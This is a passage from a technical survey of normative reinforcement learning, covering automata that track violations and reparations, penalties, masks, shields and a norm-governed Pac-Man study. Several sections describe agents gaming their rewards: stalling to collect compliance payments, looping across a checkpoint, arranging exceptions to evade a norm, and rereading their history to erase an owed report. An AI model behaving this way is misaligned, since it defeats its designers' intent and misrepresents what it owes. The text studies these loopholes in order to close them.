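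A duty's trigger and deadline don't show whether the duty continues after it is fulfilled or violated, so Hashmi and colleagues add explicit switches to their rules. One determines whether fulfilling a duty ends it, and another whether violating a maintained duty ends it. The reset for deadline duties has no such switch. A merchant who must reach the market before sunset and misses the deadline returns to the initial state and no longer has any duty to go there. That may be fine for a market that closes at sunset, but an unpaid invoice needs the extra "overdue" state.

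A third switch concerns compensation, a set of duties whose fulfilment makes up for a violation. Suppose a robot that hands out medicine before reporting must fill in an incident form, and must attend an inspection if it doesn't fill in the form. If the robot skips the form but attends the inspection, the general definition treats the early handout as compensated, because a compensating duty may itself be compensated. Under a stricter definition, the inspection makes up only for the missing form. Laws and contracts can follow either definition, so the designer has to ask whoever wrote the norm which one applies.

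### Matching several violations with several sanctions

Under norm 2, one report clears every earlier opening, so a single bit is enough. But many sanctions settle only one violation each. A litterer who throws three cans and picks up two still has one to pick up, and one fine should not settle three offences.

Mellema and Dignum solve this by counting. A violation at time $t_v$ counts as repaired once the number of repairs since $t_v$ reaches the number of violations that were unrepaired at $t_v$, including the new one. Older violations are therefore always repaired first. If someone throws cans at steps 1, 2 and 3 and picks one up at step 4 and another at step 5, the first pickup repairs the violation from step 1 and the second repairs the one from step 2. They count punishments separately in the same way, so a violation can be repaired but unpunished, or the reverse. This distinction is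 necessary for their littering norms, because a litterer who picks up the can in time owes no fine.

Counting also handles recurring duties, such as paying rent. A tenant who pays twice before the first deadline is not in violation at the second, because the count compares the number of payments with the number of deadlines. With a single "has paid" bit, the tenant would never be in violation again if the bit stayed set, and would lose credit for the advance payment if it were reset at the first deadline.

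The method assumes that repairs are interchangeable. This is true of picking up litter, where the order of the cans does not matter, but not of reports to the nurse, who learns nothing about cabinet 1 from a report about cabinet 2. If each opening needs its own report, the report should cite the number of the monitor's entry so that it clears only that entry.

### Suspending a norm and re-reading the past

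Going back one step has the same effect as making the automaton skip the step with the violation. In a method that predates the merchant game, the agent itself chooses which steps to skip. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, simulate a vacuum-cleaning robot that must keep two rooms clean at all times while a person keeps making messes. The first mess breaks this norm permanently. Every plan then has zero chance of full compliance, so a planner that only maximises that chance has no reason to clean.

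To avoid this, the robot decides at every step whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it keeps the norm, the automaton reads the step as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays where it is and the robot incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight, discounted by 0.99 per step. The weight is 1 for clean rooms, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for preventing injury to people. If a puddle would damage the robot but will evaporate in three steps, the robot suspends its cleaning duty, because the penalty of $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 \approx 2.97$ is smaller than the 200 for damage. If there is broken glass on the floor, a person could be injured, and the person changes rooms with probability 0.125 per step. Leaving the glass for even one step therefore carries an expected penalty of $1 + 40{,}000 \times 0.125 = 5{,}001$, so the robot vacuums it up despite the damage.

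The robot also reconsiders its earlier suspensions. After each step it goes back over its history and works out, for every combination of automaton states $q$ it could be in, the cheapest set of past suspensions that leads there. Call that cost $C_t(q)$, and let $V(q)$ be the expected cost of future suspensions from $q$. The robot adopts the state that minimises

$$C_t(q) + \gamma^{\,t+1}\, V(q).$$

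Its record is therefore the interpretation of the past with the lowest penalty, and later events can change it. This helps an unlucky robot, which can continue from the most favourable position consistent with what happened, but it is risky when the robot has a debt to someone else. Suppose robot B used this method, and an emergency norm with a larger weight made it hand out medicine at steps 90 and 91 before it could report. Suspending norm 2 at those two steps adds a penalty of $0.99^{90} + 0.99^{91} \approx 0.81$ times the norm's weight. Suspending it at step 40 instead, so that the automaton never reads the opening, adds only $0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$ times the weight. After the first handout, the interpretation with the lowest penalty is still that robot B owes a report. After the second, it is that robot B owes nothing, and further handouts add no penalty. A designer can prevent this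 by ruling out suspension at any step that creates a debt.

Neufeld and colleagues suspend a norm by multiplying its penalty by a switch that is 0 during the suspension, but the automaton that keeps the record still reads every step. If the care home suspended norm 2 during a fire alarm and robot B reported its opening to a nurse in the car park, the automaton would register the report. An automaton frozen during the suspension would miss it, and robot B would have to report again.

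### "No longer owed" and "never happened"

A reset returns the automaton to a state it could have been in without any violation. This is right for determining the agent's current obligations, and it keeps the state small. However, the automaton then cannot support an escalating penalty or be used to audit how often the merchant entered danger. If the reset also wiped the monitor's entries, a robot that opened the cabinet alone and reported it ten times in a shift would have the same record at the end of the day as a robot that never opened it alone.

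A latch would preserve that history, but the robot would then owe a report for the rest of the shift. Preserving the history and ending the duty to report conflict only if one record has to serve both purposes. In Mellema and Dignum's logic, a violation stays true forever, and later repairs or punishments add facts about it without deleting it. A norm that should respond to each new violation can test whether the time of the violation is the present time, which is true only at the step where it occurs. A penalty tied to that test applies once per violation, however many came before. So a permanent record does not by itself leave the second violation unpenalized. The merchant's problem arose because the penalty depended on whether a violation had ever happened.

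In the care home, the monitor can therefore keep its entry after the robot's bit is cleared. When a nurse receives the report, *unreported* becomes false, but the entry stays and now includes the step of the report. Keeping the entry also makes clearing reversible. If the ward finds out at step 120 that the person who took robot B's report was a visitor, the monitor can set *unreported* back to true, which it could not do if it had deleted the entry when the report was made.

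## Making an agent plan and learn with the record

Robot B now has rules for setting, carrying forward and clearing its record. But even a correct record makes no difference at the bedside unless it affects which action the robot picks.

### The augmented decision process

Norm 2 turns the care home into a *non-Markovian reward decision process*, which is like a Markov decision process except that the reward depends on the whole history. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues point out in *LTL and Beyond* that the best policy in such a process may not be memoryless, so a standard planner could miss it.

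The remedy is to run one automaton per norm alongside the process and make the automata's states part of the agent's state. Let $q = (q_1, \ldots, q_N)$ be the states of the $N$ automata and $\ell(s,a)$ the labels of the step in which the agent does $a$ in $s$. Let $\delta(q,\ell)$ be the states to which the automata then move, including any reset. An augmented state is a pair $(q,s)$, with transition probabilities

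$$P'\bigl((q,s),a,(q',s')\bigr) = \begin{cases} P(s,a,s') & \text{if } q' = \delta(q,\ell(s,a)), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and reward

$$R'\bigl((q,s),a\bigr) = R(s,a) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, v_i(q,s,a).$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if the step violates norm $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the penalty for violating it. The physical state changes with the same probabilities as before, and the automata update deterministically in response. Both functions depend only on the current augmented state and action, so this is an ordinary Markov decision process.

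In 1996, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove proved that an optimal policy for an equivalent process of this kind is also optimal for the history-dependent problem. In 2018, Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi showed how to build such a process from rewards written in temporal logic. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) still relies on their construction.

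Every history $h$ that ends in $s$ leaves the automata in exactly one combination of states, $q(h)$, so it corresponds to exactly one augmented state. From there, the next step has the same probabilities and the same reward in both problems, so any strategy has the same expected total reward in both. Like every Markov decision process of this kind, the augmented process has an optimal memoryless policy $\pi'$. The agent can follow $\pi'$ in the original problem by running the automata as it goes. No history-dependent strategy can do better there, because it would also do better in the augmented process, where $\pi'$ is optimal.

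The theorem guarantees the best policy for the penalties the designer chose, but that policy may still break norms if the penalties are too small. The theorem also holds only for the automata the designer built. Because resets change the timing of penalties, Neufeld and colleagues write them into the transition function and analyse the augmented process directly in their 2025 work on the merchant.

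Suppose that in the care home a delivered dose earns 10 points, a breach of norm 2 loses 50, and the discount factor is 0.99 per step. Robot A, at the bedside with nothing owed, gets 10 points for handing over the medicine. Robot B would get $10 - 50 = -40$ for doing the same. If the nearest nurse is 10 steps away, robot B can walk there, report and return in 21 steps. Delivering the dose then is worth $10 \times 0.99^{21} \approx 8.1$ points, so robot B turns back to report first.

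A planner also works this out in advance. Suppose robot B passes a nurse at step 60, when it is 30 steps from the patient. If it reports there, the dose is delayed by one step and is worth $10 \times 0.99^{31} \approx 7.3$ points. If it walks on and turns back later, the dose is worth $10 \times 0.99^{51} \approx 6.0$. The robot therefore reports as it passes the nurse, even though no rule rewards reporting.

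A *reward machine* expresses the same idea in another form. Camacho and colleagues define it as an automaton that outputs a memoryless reward function at each step. For norm 2, the machine would output the ordinary reward function in the state "nothing owed" and one with a penalty for handouts in the state "report owed". Camacho and colleagues propose using software to translate several kinds of temporal logic and regular expressions into reward machines, so that one learning algorithm works for all of them.

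### Why the agent has to see the record

A designer might leave the record in the outside monitor and let the monitor subtract the penalties. The robot would then gain 10 points for some handouts and lose 40 for others, with nothing in its state to tell them apart. If robots owe a report on 5% of their arrivals at a bedside, a learner that cannot see the record estimates the average value of a handout as $10 - 0.05 \times 50 = 7.5$ points, so it always hands out the medicine. Raising the penalty to 500 changes the average to $-15$, and the robot never hands out the medicine. No penalty makes the robot act differently when it owes a report.

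*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) tested this on a grid with letters on some squares. The agent had to visit a square showing a number $N$, then B, then C, then D $N$ times, with $N$ always 1 in this comparison. Any letter out of order ended the attempt, so moving to C was right or wrong depending on whether the agent had already visited B. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes. Agents that saw the monitor's state learned to succeed every time, whether or not they also received small rewards for progress. Agents trained with RMLGym, an earlier system that hides the monitor's state, did not learn the task reliably.

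The two systems used different training settings, which makes them harder to compare. The agents that could see the monitor's state started by choosing 40% of their actions at random, and this rate was repeatedly multiplied by 0.99. The RMLGym agents started at 75%, with a multiplier of 0.999. If the rate was reduced once per episode, the RMLGym agents were still choosing 28% of their actions at random at the end of training, which would cause failures however much they had learned. But Donnelly and colleagues took the RMLGym settings from a search for the ones that worked best, and the averaging argument predicts the same result.

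Their monitors can also store numbers without the fixed limit that a finite automaton has. This would cover the version of norm 2 in which every opening needs its own report. However, the set of monitor states can then become infinite, in which case simple table-based learning is no longer guaranteed to converge. In a second experiment they limited $N$ to at most 10, and the agents learned the task for every value. A rival method whose designers had listed the values 1 to 3 in advance failed from 4 upwards.

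If nobody can supply the automaton, the agent has to find it or develop its own memory. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) uses the perfect machine state as the benchmark for such agents, because adding it to the observation makes the problem memoryless. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) describes agents that infer the machine while they learn. These agents performed optimally in finite environments and well, but not optimally, in infinite ones. This is encouraging for tasks with frequent rewards, but a robot that almost never opens the cabinet alone would have very little data from which to infer norm 2.

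Once the agent can see the record, a designer can use it in three main ways.

| Design | Effect of an unreported breach at the bedside | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Handing out medicine costs points | A weight for each norm |
| Mask or shield | Handing out medicine is not available | A condition for each action, or a model of the environment from which software derives one |
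| Queue of duties | "Report to a nurse" is already on the robot's list, ahead of its ordinary work | A trigger, a goal and a time limit for each duty |

### Penalties and the agent that stalls

De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the *restraining bolt* in 2019 and named it after a device that keeps droids obedient in Star Wars. The original version rewards the agent at each step at which the history so far satisfies a formula. This suits a task such as "visit these squares in order" but suits conditional norms badly. An agent also satisfies "if you are at a tree, do not cut it" when it is not at a tree, so it can stay away from trees and collect the reward for as long as the episode lasts. Neufeld and colleagues found that their agents got stuck in cycles for this reason.

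They work through a small example with a merchant standing in a dangerous square. The merchant earns 50 points for each resource it collects and 100 for each one it unloads at the market. A bolt pays it $w$ points per step for not cutting wood. Three policies matter. The merchant can obey the norm and sell only ore, or cut the tree as well and sell both. Or it can stay where it is and keep trying to escape from bandits, which never works, until the game ends after 15 attempts with a loss of 50 points. With discount factor $\gamma$, the values are

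$$\begin{aligned}
V_{\text{obey}} &= 50\gamma^2 + 100\gamma^{10} + w\sum_{i=0}^{9}\gamma^i, \\
V_{\text{cut}} &= 50\gamma^2 + 50\gamma^4 + 200\gamma^{10} + w\sum_{i=0}^{9}\gamma^i - w\gamma^4, \\
V_{\text{stall}} &= w\sum_{i=0}^{14}\gamma^i - 50\gamma^{15}.
\end{aligned}$$

Obeying beats cutting only if $w > 50 + 100\gamma^6$. Obeying beats stalling only if

$$w < \frac{50 + 100\gamma^8 + 50\gamma^{13}}{\gamma^8\sum_{i=0}^{4}\gamma^i},$$

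because the stalling merchant collects the payment for five extra steps. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward has to exceed 103.1 and stay below 60.0, so no reward works.

The lower limit, however, assumes that the merchant loses the compliance reward only at the step in which it cuts the tree. Taken literally, "never cut wood" stays false from then on, so a bolt without a reset would withhold the reward at that step and the five after it. Dividing 103.1 by $\sum_{i=0}^{5}\gamma^i \approx 4.69$ gives a new lower limit of 22.0, and any reward between 22.0 and 60.0 works on this map. But that bolt has the same fault as a latch, since the merchant would lose no further reward by cutting a second tree. Rewarding compliance here therefore means choosing between an agent that may stall and one that faces no penalty for later violations.

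*Normative restraining bolts*, the kind used to train the pacifist merchant, instead penalize each violation by $w$. The sums disappear from all three values, so stalling is worth $-50\gamma^{15}$ and obeying is always better than stalling. As before, obeying is better than cutting if $w$ exceeds 103.1, but $w$ no longer has an upper limit.

Penalties do not prevent every kind of stalling. On the larger map from the merchant game, the only way to the market leads through a dangerous area. Neufeld and colleagues found that a merchant whose only norm was to avoid danger circled near its home until time ran out. It earned no reward for waiting, but it would have lost more than it gained by making the trip.

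Their *ordered normative restraining bolts* let the designer rank the norms instead of guessing penalties. The policies that violate the top norm least are kept, then those among them that violate the second norm least, and so on, with the agent's own task considered last. An algorithm finds the policies that are optimal for at least one choice of weights, picks the one that respects the ranking, and solves a linear program for the smallest weights that make that policy optimal. With "reach the market before sunset" ranked above "avoid danger", the merchant crosses the first dangerous area and avoids the second.

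The computed weights were 15.5 for the sunset norm and 57.5 for the danger norm, so the more important norm got the smaller penalty. This is presumably because the merchant already goes to the market to earn income, while the extra resources beyond the second dangerous area give it a reason to break the danger norm. A penalty therefore measures how much it takes to outweigh the gain from breaking a norm in a particular environment. It would be a mistake to treat it as a measure of the norm's importance or to reuse it in another care home with a different floor plan.

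### Masks and shields

An agent trained with penalties learns by breaking norms and being penalised for it, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a hospital ward. A *mask* instead removes forbidden actions from the agent's choices. The pure-past formulas of Varricchione and colleagues serve as such a mask, with one formula per action.

They prove that an agent that learns over both the state and the truth values of the formulas can find an optimal policy among those that respect the mask. The agent also never breaks the mask's rules during training. The proof is similar to that of the equivalence theorem, with truth values in place of automaton states, and assumes that the agent always has at least one permitted action.

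A *shield* also restricts the agent's actions, but the designer specifies how the whole system must behave and supplies a simplified model of the environment. Software then treats the problem as a game against the environment, finds the states from which the agent can stay safe whatever happens, and permits only actions that lead to those states. With a mask, the designer has to work out the consequences of actions in advance. In the water-tank example, the valve has a three-second limit, and the level must also stay between 0 and 100 litres. The level can rise by up to 2 litres per second, so the mask permits opening the valve only at 93 litres or below, which means the level reaches at most 99 before the valve can close again.

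Varricchione and colleagues prove that a mask with access to the same information can constrain an agent exactly as any shield does. Which one is easier to write depends on the norm. Norm 2 doesn't require looking ahead, because holding back the medicine is always allowed, but a duty to pass on a patient's request within 20 steps does require it. If the nurse is 8 steps away, a mask that blocks only the missed deadline acts too late. The mask has to make the robot leave while it still has enough steps to reach the nurse in time.

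They compared a mask with an original restraining bolt on the robot waiter with its once-only and alcohol rules. Both agents trained in 10 runs of 4,000 episodes with four guests. The masked agent earned more and learned to complete all the deliveries sooner, apparently because it had fewer actions to try. The mask made violations impossible, while the agent with the bolt had a median of 164.5. If that is the count for a whole run, the agent broke a rule about once every 24 episodes.

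A second experiment used a record to close a loophole in a reward. A boat is supposed to sail clockwise around a track with a checkpoint on each side. It loses 1 point per step and gains 3 whenever it enters a checkpoint in the clockwise direction, so moving back and forth across one checkpoint earns a net 1 point every two steps. The mask lets the boat move west, for example, only if the last checkpoint it visited was the southern or eastern one. The masked agent learned to score 100 out of 100, while the unmasked agent scored 0, having made as many anticlockwise moves as clockwise ones.

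Masks fit contrary-to-duty obligations less well. If two norms conflict and together forbid every action, a masked agent has none to take, whereas a penalised agent picks the breach with the smallest penalty. A robot whose mask blocks unattended openings also never reaches "report owed" in the simulator, so it never learns to find a nurse from there. If a breach happens on the ward anyway, the robot will be in a part of the augmented state it has never visited. Starting some training episodes in "report owed" would fix this.

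### A queue of duties

In the river simulation by Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, agents switch between two ways of planning, both simpler than planning over an augmented state. Normally, an agent maximises its own rewards minus penalties for breaking prohibitions, and ignores obligations. When an event triggers an obligation, the agent adds it to its queue and plans a route to the obligation's goal. In this mode, it gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, loses reward for its actions and for any prohibition it breaks, and ignores apples.

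This is much easier to compute than a plan over every combination of pending duties, and an observer can see at any moment what the agent is trying to do. But the agent doesn't foresee duties it may incur later. A robot that plans this way would ignore the detour to report to a nurse when deciding whether to open the cabinet alone, because the duty to report does not yet exist.

These agents take duties in order of arrival, which can also cause avoidable violations. Suppose a robot has 30 steps to fetch a blanket, which takes 12. One step later, a patient asks for water within 10 steps, which takes 5. The water will be late if the robot fetches the blanket first, but here it could meet both deadlines by taking the duty with the earlier deadline first.

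The simulation also suggests that agents may lose obligations if they keep changing which norms they follow. In some experiments, agents were unsure which norms were in force, so every 10 steps they drew a random set to follow, weighted by their beliefs. An agent that was cleaning the river stopped if the new set didn't include the cleaning norm. Over several generations, the agents forgot all the obligations they had started with, even when each agent lived for 600 steps, while a prohibition survived lifespans of only 50 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan name the redrawing as one possible cause, along with agents having fewer chances to observe obligations.

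Arithmetic supports their suspicion. If an agent believes in a norm with probability 0.7 and has to draw it twice more to finish a duty, it finishes only about half the time. An unlucky draw only suspends a prohibition for 10 steps, because a prohibition has nothing to finish. An agent with uncertain norms should therefore decide whether to accept a duty when it arises, and then keep an accepted duty in the record until one of the grounds for clearing it applies.

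### The Pac-Man study

The largest test of penalties with automata is the 2026 study by Neufeld and colleagues. It uses a version of Pac-Man with a maze of 5 by 18 squares, 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts. After eating a power pellet, the player can eat the ghosts for a while and earns 200 points for each. The highest possible score is 1,795.

They combined four norms in different ways:

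- "Vegan" forbids eating ghosts.
- A permission makes an exception for blue ghosts.
- "Hungry" requires the player to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.
- "Penalty", the contrary-to-duty obligation, requires it to give up a turn after eating a ghost.

The hungry norm takes priority over the vegan norm.

The players were neural networks, which estimate the value of actions instead of storing a table. Each network received 83 numbers describing the game together with the current state of every automaton. Neufeld and colleagues trained them with two standard algorithms, deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). They ran 100 trials per combination of norms to search for good penalties. For the final results, they trained 20 new players with each algorithm and had each play 10,000 games.

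The table shows average violations per game for players without norms and for players under the hungry, vegan and penalty norms together.

| Player | Hungry | Vegan | Penalty | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no norms | 0.65 | 3.71 | 3.43 | 84% |
| PPO, no norms | 0.73 | 3.64 | 3.39 | 85% |
| DQN, three norms | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0 | 77% |
| PPO, three norms | 0.03 | 1.10 | 0.003 | 90% |

The best possible result is one vegan violation per game, because a player can satisfy the hungry norm only by eating a ghost. The PPO players came close to it. Neufeld and colleagues report that these players failed to give up a turn after eating a ghost 0.08% of all possible times. As a share of the ghosts the players ate, the rate is about 0.3%, or one in 340. Players without norms failed to give up a turn after more than 90% of the ghosts they ate.

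So neural networks can learn a contrary-to-duty obligation almost perfectly from penalties. But this obligation falls due on the next move, so the player hardly has to remember anything. Robot B has to remember its debt for 50 steps while doing other work. The hungry norm is a better test of memory, since the player has to remember whether it has eaten a ghost. It was also harder to learn. Under the hungry and vegan norms alone, DQN players broke the hungry norm in 41% of games and PPO players in 4%.

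Access to the automaton's state did not always let players learn the norms. Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN players on images of the game, again with the automaton states added. These players learned the vegan norm, with 0.0009 violations per game, and learned the hungry norm when trained on it alone. Training failed when the two norms conflicted, and the study has no successful image-based player for the penalty norm. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to delay. The penalty for not eating a ghost arrives only when the score reaches 100, long after the player has missed its chances to eat one, while the penalty for eating one is immediate.

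The study also gives a reason not to rank norms strictly. If avoiding collisions is a self-driving car's top norm, a strict ranking keeps the car parked, because any trip carries some risk of collision. Neufeld and colleagues instead chose penalties using a score in which each rank counts $b$ times as much as the one below it, with $b = 10$. When they raised $b$, bringing the score closer to a strict ranking, compliance with the top norm improved only slightly and violations of the norm below it rose considerably.

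### Avoiding a norm by arranging an exception

An agent that plans over the augmented state will find any route on which no penalty applies, including routes the norm's author never intended. An earlier vegan Pac-Man had an exception that let the player eat adjacent orange ghosts in self-defence. Eating ghosts earned points, so the player had a reason to walk up to them. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*, where an agent formally complies with a norm but exploits a loophole to defeat its purpose. In one of his examples, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late. It waits at a stop to pick up more passengers, becomes late, and then speeds.

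Larger penalties do not help, because the agent never incurs one. Removing the exception would punish trams that did not cause their own delay. The two trams differ in how they became late, but by the time they speed up, both are behind schedule. This is the two-histories test again, so the agent needs an additional record, showing who brought about the exception.

Alcaraz's agents keep such a record. While learning, an agent estimates how likely each action is to lead to an exception. If it picks an action when another would have made the exception less likely, it counts as responsible, and it records this for the rest of the episode. From then on, acting against the norm counts against it even though the exception applies. Alcaraz proposes three rankings that use this record.

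- *Lex* minimises violations first, then acts against a norm whose exception the agent brought about, and only then maximises reward.
- *Lex-C* adds two more aims before reward: to reach the agent's goals, and to reach them by the route that departs least from the norms. A car that finds the road blocked would take a detour if there is one, even though the blockage permits it to drive on the pavement.
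- *Lex-O* also excuses an agent that brought about the exception while pursuing another goal in a fully compliant way. A building may buy power from the national grid only when it has taken less than its share from a local pool. If it took less in order to help its neighbours, Lex-O lets it buy.

The test cases for these rankings are six small environments without chance events, each reduced to a handful of states. They are enough to check the logic of the rankings, but not how the rankings would work with learned estimates in a busy ward. One likely difficulty is that all three rankings are strict, so an agent facing a small but unavoidable risk of violation could end up like the car in the garage. Another is that the test for responsibility ignores reasons. A tram that brakes for a pedestrian counts as responsible for being late, because it chose an action that made lateness more likely.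 The tram would be excused under Lex-O only if the designer had listed sparing pedestrians among its goals.

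## Estimating what the record costs

The robots and agents in the earlier examples needed more and more records: one bit for an unreported breach, one per patient for a once-only permission, a countdown for each deadline, and another bit for who brought about an exception. Each record takes up storage, multiplies the number of states, lengthens training and adds computation to every step. These effects grow at very different rates, so a record that fits in four bytes can still make a planner's table too large for any computer.

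### How records multiply states

Suppose the care-home robot has 10,000 ordinary states and 20 actions. Every value of a record can occur in every ordinary state, so the number of augmented states is 10,000 multiplied by the number of values each independent record can take. The table below assumes a planner stores one 8-byte number for each action in each augmented state. The last column gives the number of inputs the same records would add to a neural network.

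| Records | Combinations | Augmented states | Planner's table | Network inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10,000 | 1.6 MB | 0 |
| *Unreported* | 2 | 20,000 | 3.2 MB | 1 |
| One 20-step deadline | 21 | 210,000 | 34 MB | 2 |
| Ten independent bits | 1,024 | 10.24 million | 1.6 GB | 10 |
| One bit for each of 30 patients | 1.07 billion | 10.7 trillion | 1.7 million GB | 30 |

The deadline needs a counter, because a single "request waiting" bit would look the same with 15 steps left as with one. A table can use the values 1 to 20 for the steps left and 0 for "nothing due". This coding is awkward for a network because it puts "nothing due" next to "one step left". Two inputs, one for whether a duty is pending and one for the time left, avoid the problem.

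Storing the record itself takes almost no space. The 30 patients' bits fit in four bytes, and a monitor can keep a full entry for every cabinet opening in a small file.

### Tables and networks

In a table, updating one entry leaves the others unchanged, so the robot has to gather experience for each entry separately. Trying every action once in every state takes at least 1,000 shifts of 200 steps without any records, and about a million shifts with ten bits of records. At one shift a day, that is about 2,800 years, so the training has to happen in a simulator.

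A record that is rarely set slows learning more than the number of states suggests. *Unreported* only doubles the number of states, but if the robot owes a report on 1% of its steps, it gets about a hundred times less experience of owing a report than of owing nothing.

A designer can avoid much of this because the record does not affect how trays and doors behave. After one real step, the learner can work out what the reward and the next record would have been for every other value of the record, and update those entries too. Donnelly and colleagues included this *counterfactual* learning in their comparison on the letter grid. On the values of $N$ that every method could handle, a counting machine with counterfactual learning learned fastest, the same machine without it learned slowest, and their own monitors came in between. Counterfactual learning needs less experience but more computation,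 since with ten bits each real step can require 1,024 updates.

A neural network can avoid the multiplication by taking the record as extra inputs. In the Pac-Man study, Neufeld and colleagues note that the augmented state space grows by a factor exponential in the number of norms. They gave the network one input per automaton state, set to 1 for the current state and 0 for the others, so the automata's state counts are added rather than multiplied. Ten bits supplied directly add ten inputs, or 640 weights if the first layer has 64 units. The network can also generalise. If it learns not to give a second sleeping tablet to patients 1 to 20, it may need little further training for patient 21, whereas a table has to learn that case from scratch.

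Under standard conditions, a table-based learner that keeps trying every action in every state converges on the best policy. A network loses this guarantee because it uses the same weights for many states, so training on the common ones can overwrite what it had learned about the rare ones. The equivalence theorem still implies that a best memoryless policy exists over the augmented state, but the network may not find it. For example, a network trained almost entirely on shifts without a breach might value a handout about equally whether *unreported* is true or false.

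### Double-exponential shields and linear masks

Published comparisons of methods can make the cost of a record look either hopeless or trivial. Varricchione and colleagues report that building a shield takes time double exponential in the length of the formula, while a pure-past mask stores a number of truth values that is only linear in it. If $n$ is the length of the formula, the relevant quantities grow roughly as

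$$n \ \text{stored bits}, \qquad 2^{n} \ \text{combinations of bits}, \qquad 2^{2^{n}} \ \text{states in the worst case for a shield}.$$

For $n = 5$ these are 5, 32 and about 4.3 billion.

Part of the gap comes from comparing bits with states. Varricchione and colleagues report that, in their method, the mask adds a linear number of features to the state but multiplies the number of states by a single exponential. The linear increase is the main concern when the agent uses a network, and the exponential one when it uses a table. The true number of states may be lower, because some truth values imply others.

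Software that builds a shield works out which actions could lead to trouble later, but the designer of a mask has to do this by hand. The linear figure does not include the designer's time.

It also takes the length of the formula as given. To prove that a mask can do whatever a shield can, Varricchione and colleagues build a formula for each action by listing the combinations of environment state, observation and automaton state in which the shield would allow that action. The number of values such a mask stores grows linearly with the length of its formula, but the formula can be enormous.

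*LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) makes a fairer comparison by giving both logics the same task, *synthesis*, in which software looks for a strategy that satisfies a formula whatever the environment does. In the worst case, this takes double-exponential time for ordinary future-looking logic, but at most single-exponential time for an extended version of pure-past logic. However, some properties take exponentially more space to write in the past form, and others in the future form. The past form therefore saves one exponential in time when the formulas are equally long, but a designer can lose that saving on a norm that needs a much longer formula in the past form.

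These are also worst cases. In their 2025 work on the merchant, Neufeld and colleagues observe that an automaton's size depends on how many temporal operators the formula has and how deeply they are nested, and that the automata for many norms, if not most, stay manageable. Norms 1 and 2 together needed two states. For monitors that output a numerical reward, *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves that the number of states grows only linearly with the size of the formula.

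### What researchers have measured

The largest memory figure in this literature is for choosing penalties rather than storing records. Neufeld and colleagues needed about 2.5 hours on one processor core to compute the smallest penalties for "reach the market before sunset" and "avoid danger". They first reported using less than 256 GB of memory, then "up to 256 GB" in a later paper, so the figure is best read as an upper limit.

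Their algorithm must find every policy that is optimal for some choice of penalties. With $|A|$ actions and $|S|$ augmented states, there can be as many as $|A|^{|S|}$ such policies. One extra bit doubles $|S|$ and so squares that limit. In practice the algorithm can skip combinations that the agent never reaches, and it has to run only once, before training. If the designer later suspends a norm, the set of policies is still valid, and only the much smaller penalty calculation may need repeating.

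The number of norms does not by itself explain the computing resources required. The same researchers computed penalties for two other pairs of norms on a machine with 16 GB. The pair that needed more resources than these was the only one with a deadline, and so the only one that needed memory of earlier steps. It was also the only pair whose norms conflicted, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the deadline from that of the conflict.

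For Pac-Man the algorithm was out of reach, and Neufeld and colleagues searched for penalties by trial. Each player trained for between 2.5 and 20 million steps:

| Norms | Training steps that gave good results |
|---|---|
| Vegan | 2.5 million (DQN) |
| Vegan, with the exception for blue ghosts | 5 to 10 million (DQN) |
| Hungry | 10 million (PPO), 20 million (DQN) |
| Hungry and vegan, with or without the penalty norm | 20 million (PPO) |

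Finding the penalties took far more compute than training the final player. Training one player for 20 million steps took around 5 hours on one core. The search used 100 trials for each combination of norms, with five players per trial. At 20 million steps per player, that comes to about 2,500 core-hours per combination, or more than 100 days on a single core.

The evidence that memory caused the budgets to rise is weak. The exception for blue ghosts needs no memory but still raised the budget. Neufeld and colleagues did not look for the smallest budget that works without norms. They also tried at most 20 million steps, so the hardest combinations might have benefited from more.

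An agent can also need a lot of computation if it reasons about its norms from scratch at each step. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) trained the merchant with a theorem prover that checked every step for violations, and 500 episodes of training took 733 milliseconds. Neufeld then ran the prover in advance on every combination of relevant labels and actions and stored the number of violations in a table, which cut the training time to 3.3 milliseconds. Building the table took 484 milliseconds, so it saved time overall after about 330 episodes.

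That table also grows exponentially, because $k$ labels have $2^k$ combinations. With 20 actions, ten labels require 20,480 runs of the prover and 30 labels require 21 billion. The prover's logic cannot handle norms about time either. For norm 2, a designer could work around this by using an automaton to maintain *unreported* and passing it to the prover as an extra label.

### Ways to shrink the record

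The safest way to shrink the record is to merge automaton states whose differences never affect a later verdict, because this changes nothing the agent ought to do. Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025), in *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning*, call the size of the automaton a major limit on planning with temporal goals. Their method significantly reduced the number of states on benchmark goals from more than eight sources. They also build automata directly for goals that the agent must achieve again and again, with a worst case that is single exponential rather than double exponential in the length of the formula. Their automata may allow several next states at a step, and the agent chooses among them. Having this choice does not change the best achievable result, but it gives the agent more actions to learn about.

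Merging bits across norms can remove more states. Suppose the ten bits record ten kinds of breach, the robot may not hand out medicine after any of them until it has reported, and one report covers them all. A single bit is then enough to reach the same verdicts, which reduces the 10.24 million states to 20,000. However, the robot can no longer tell the nurse which breach it is reporting unless it looks this up in the monitor's log.

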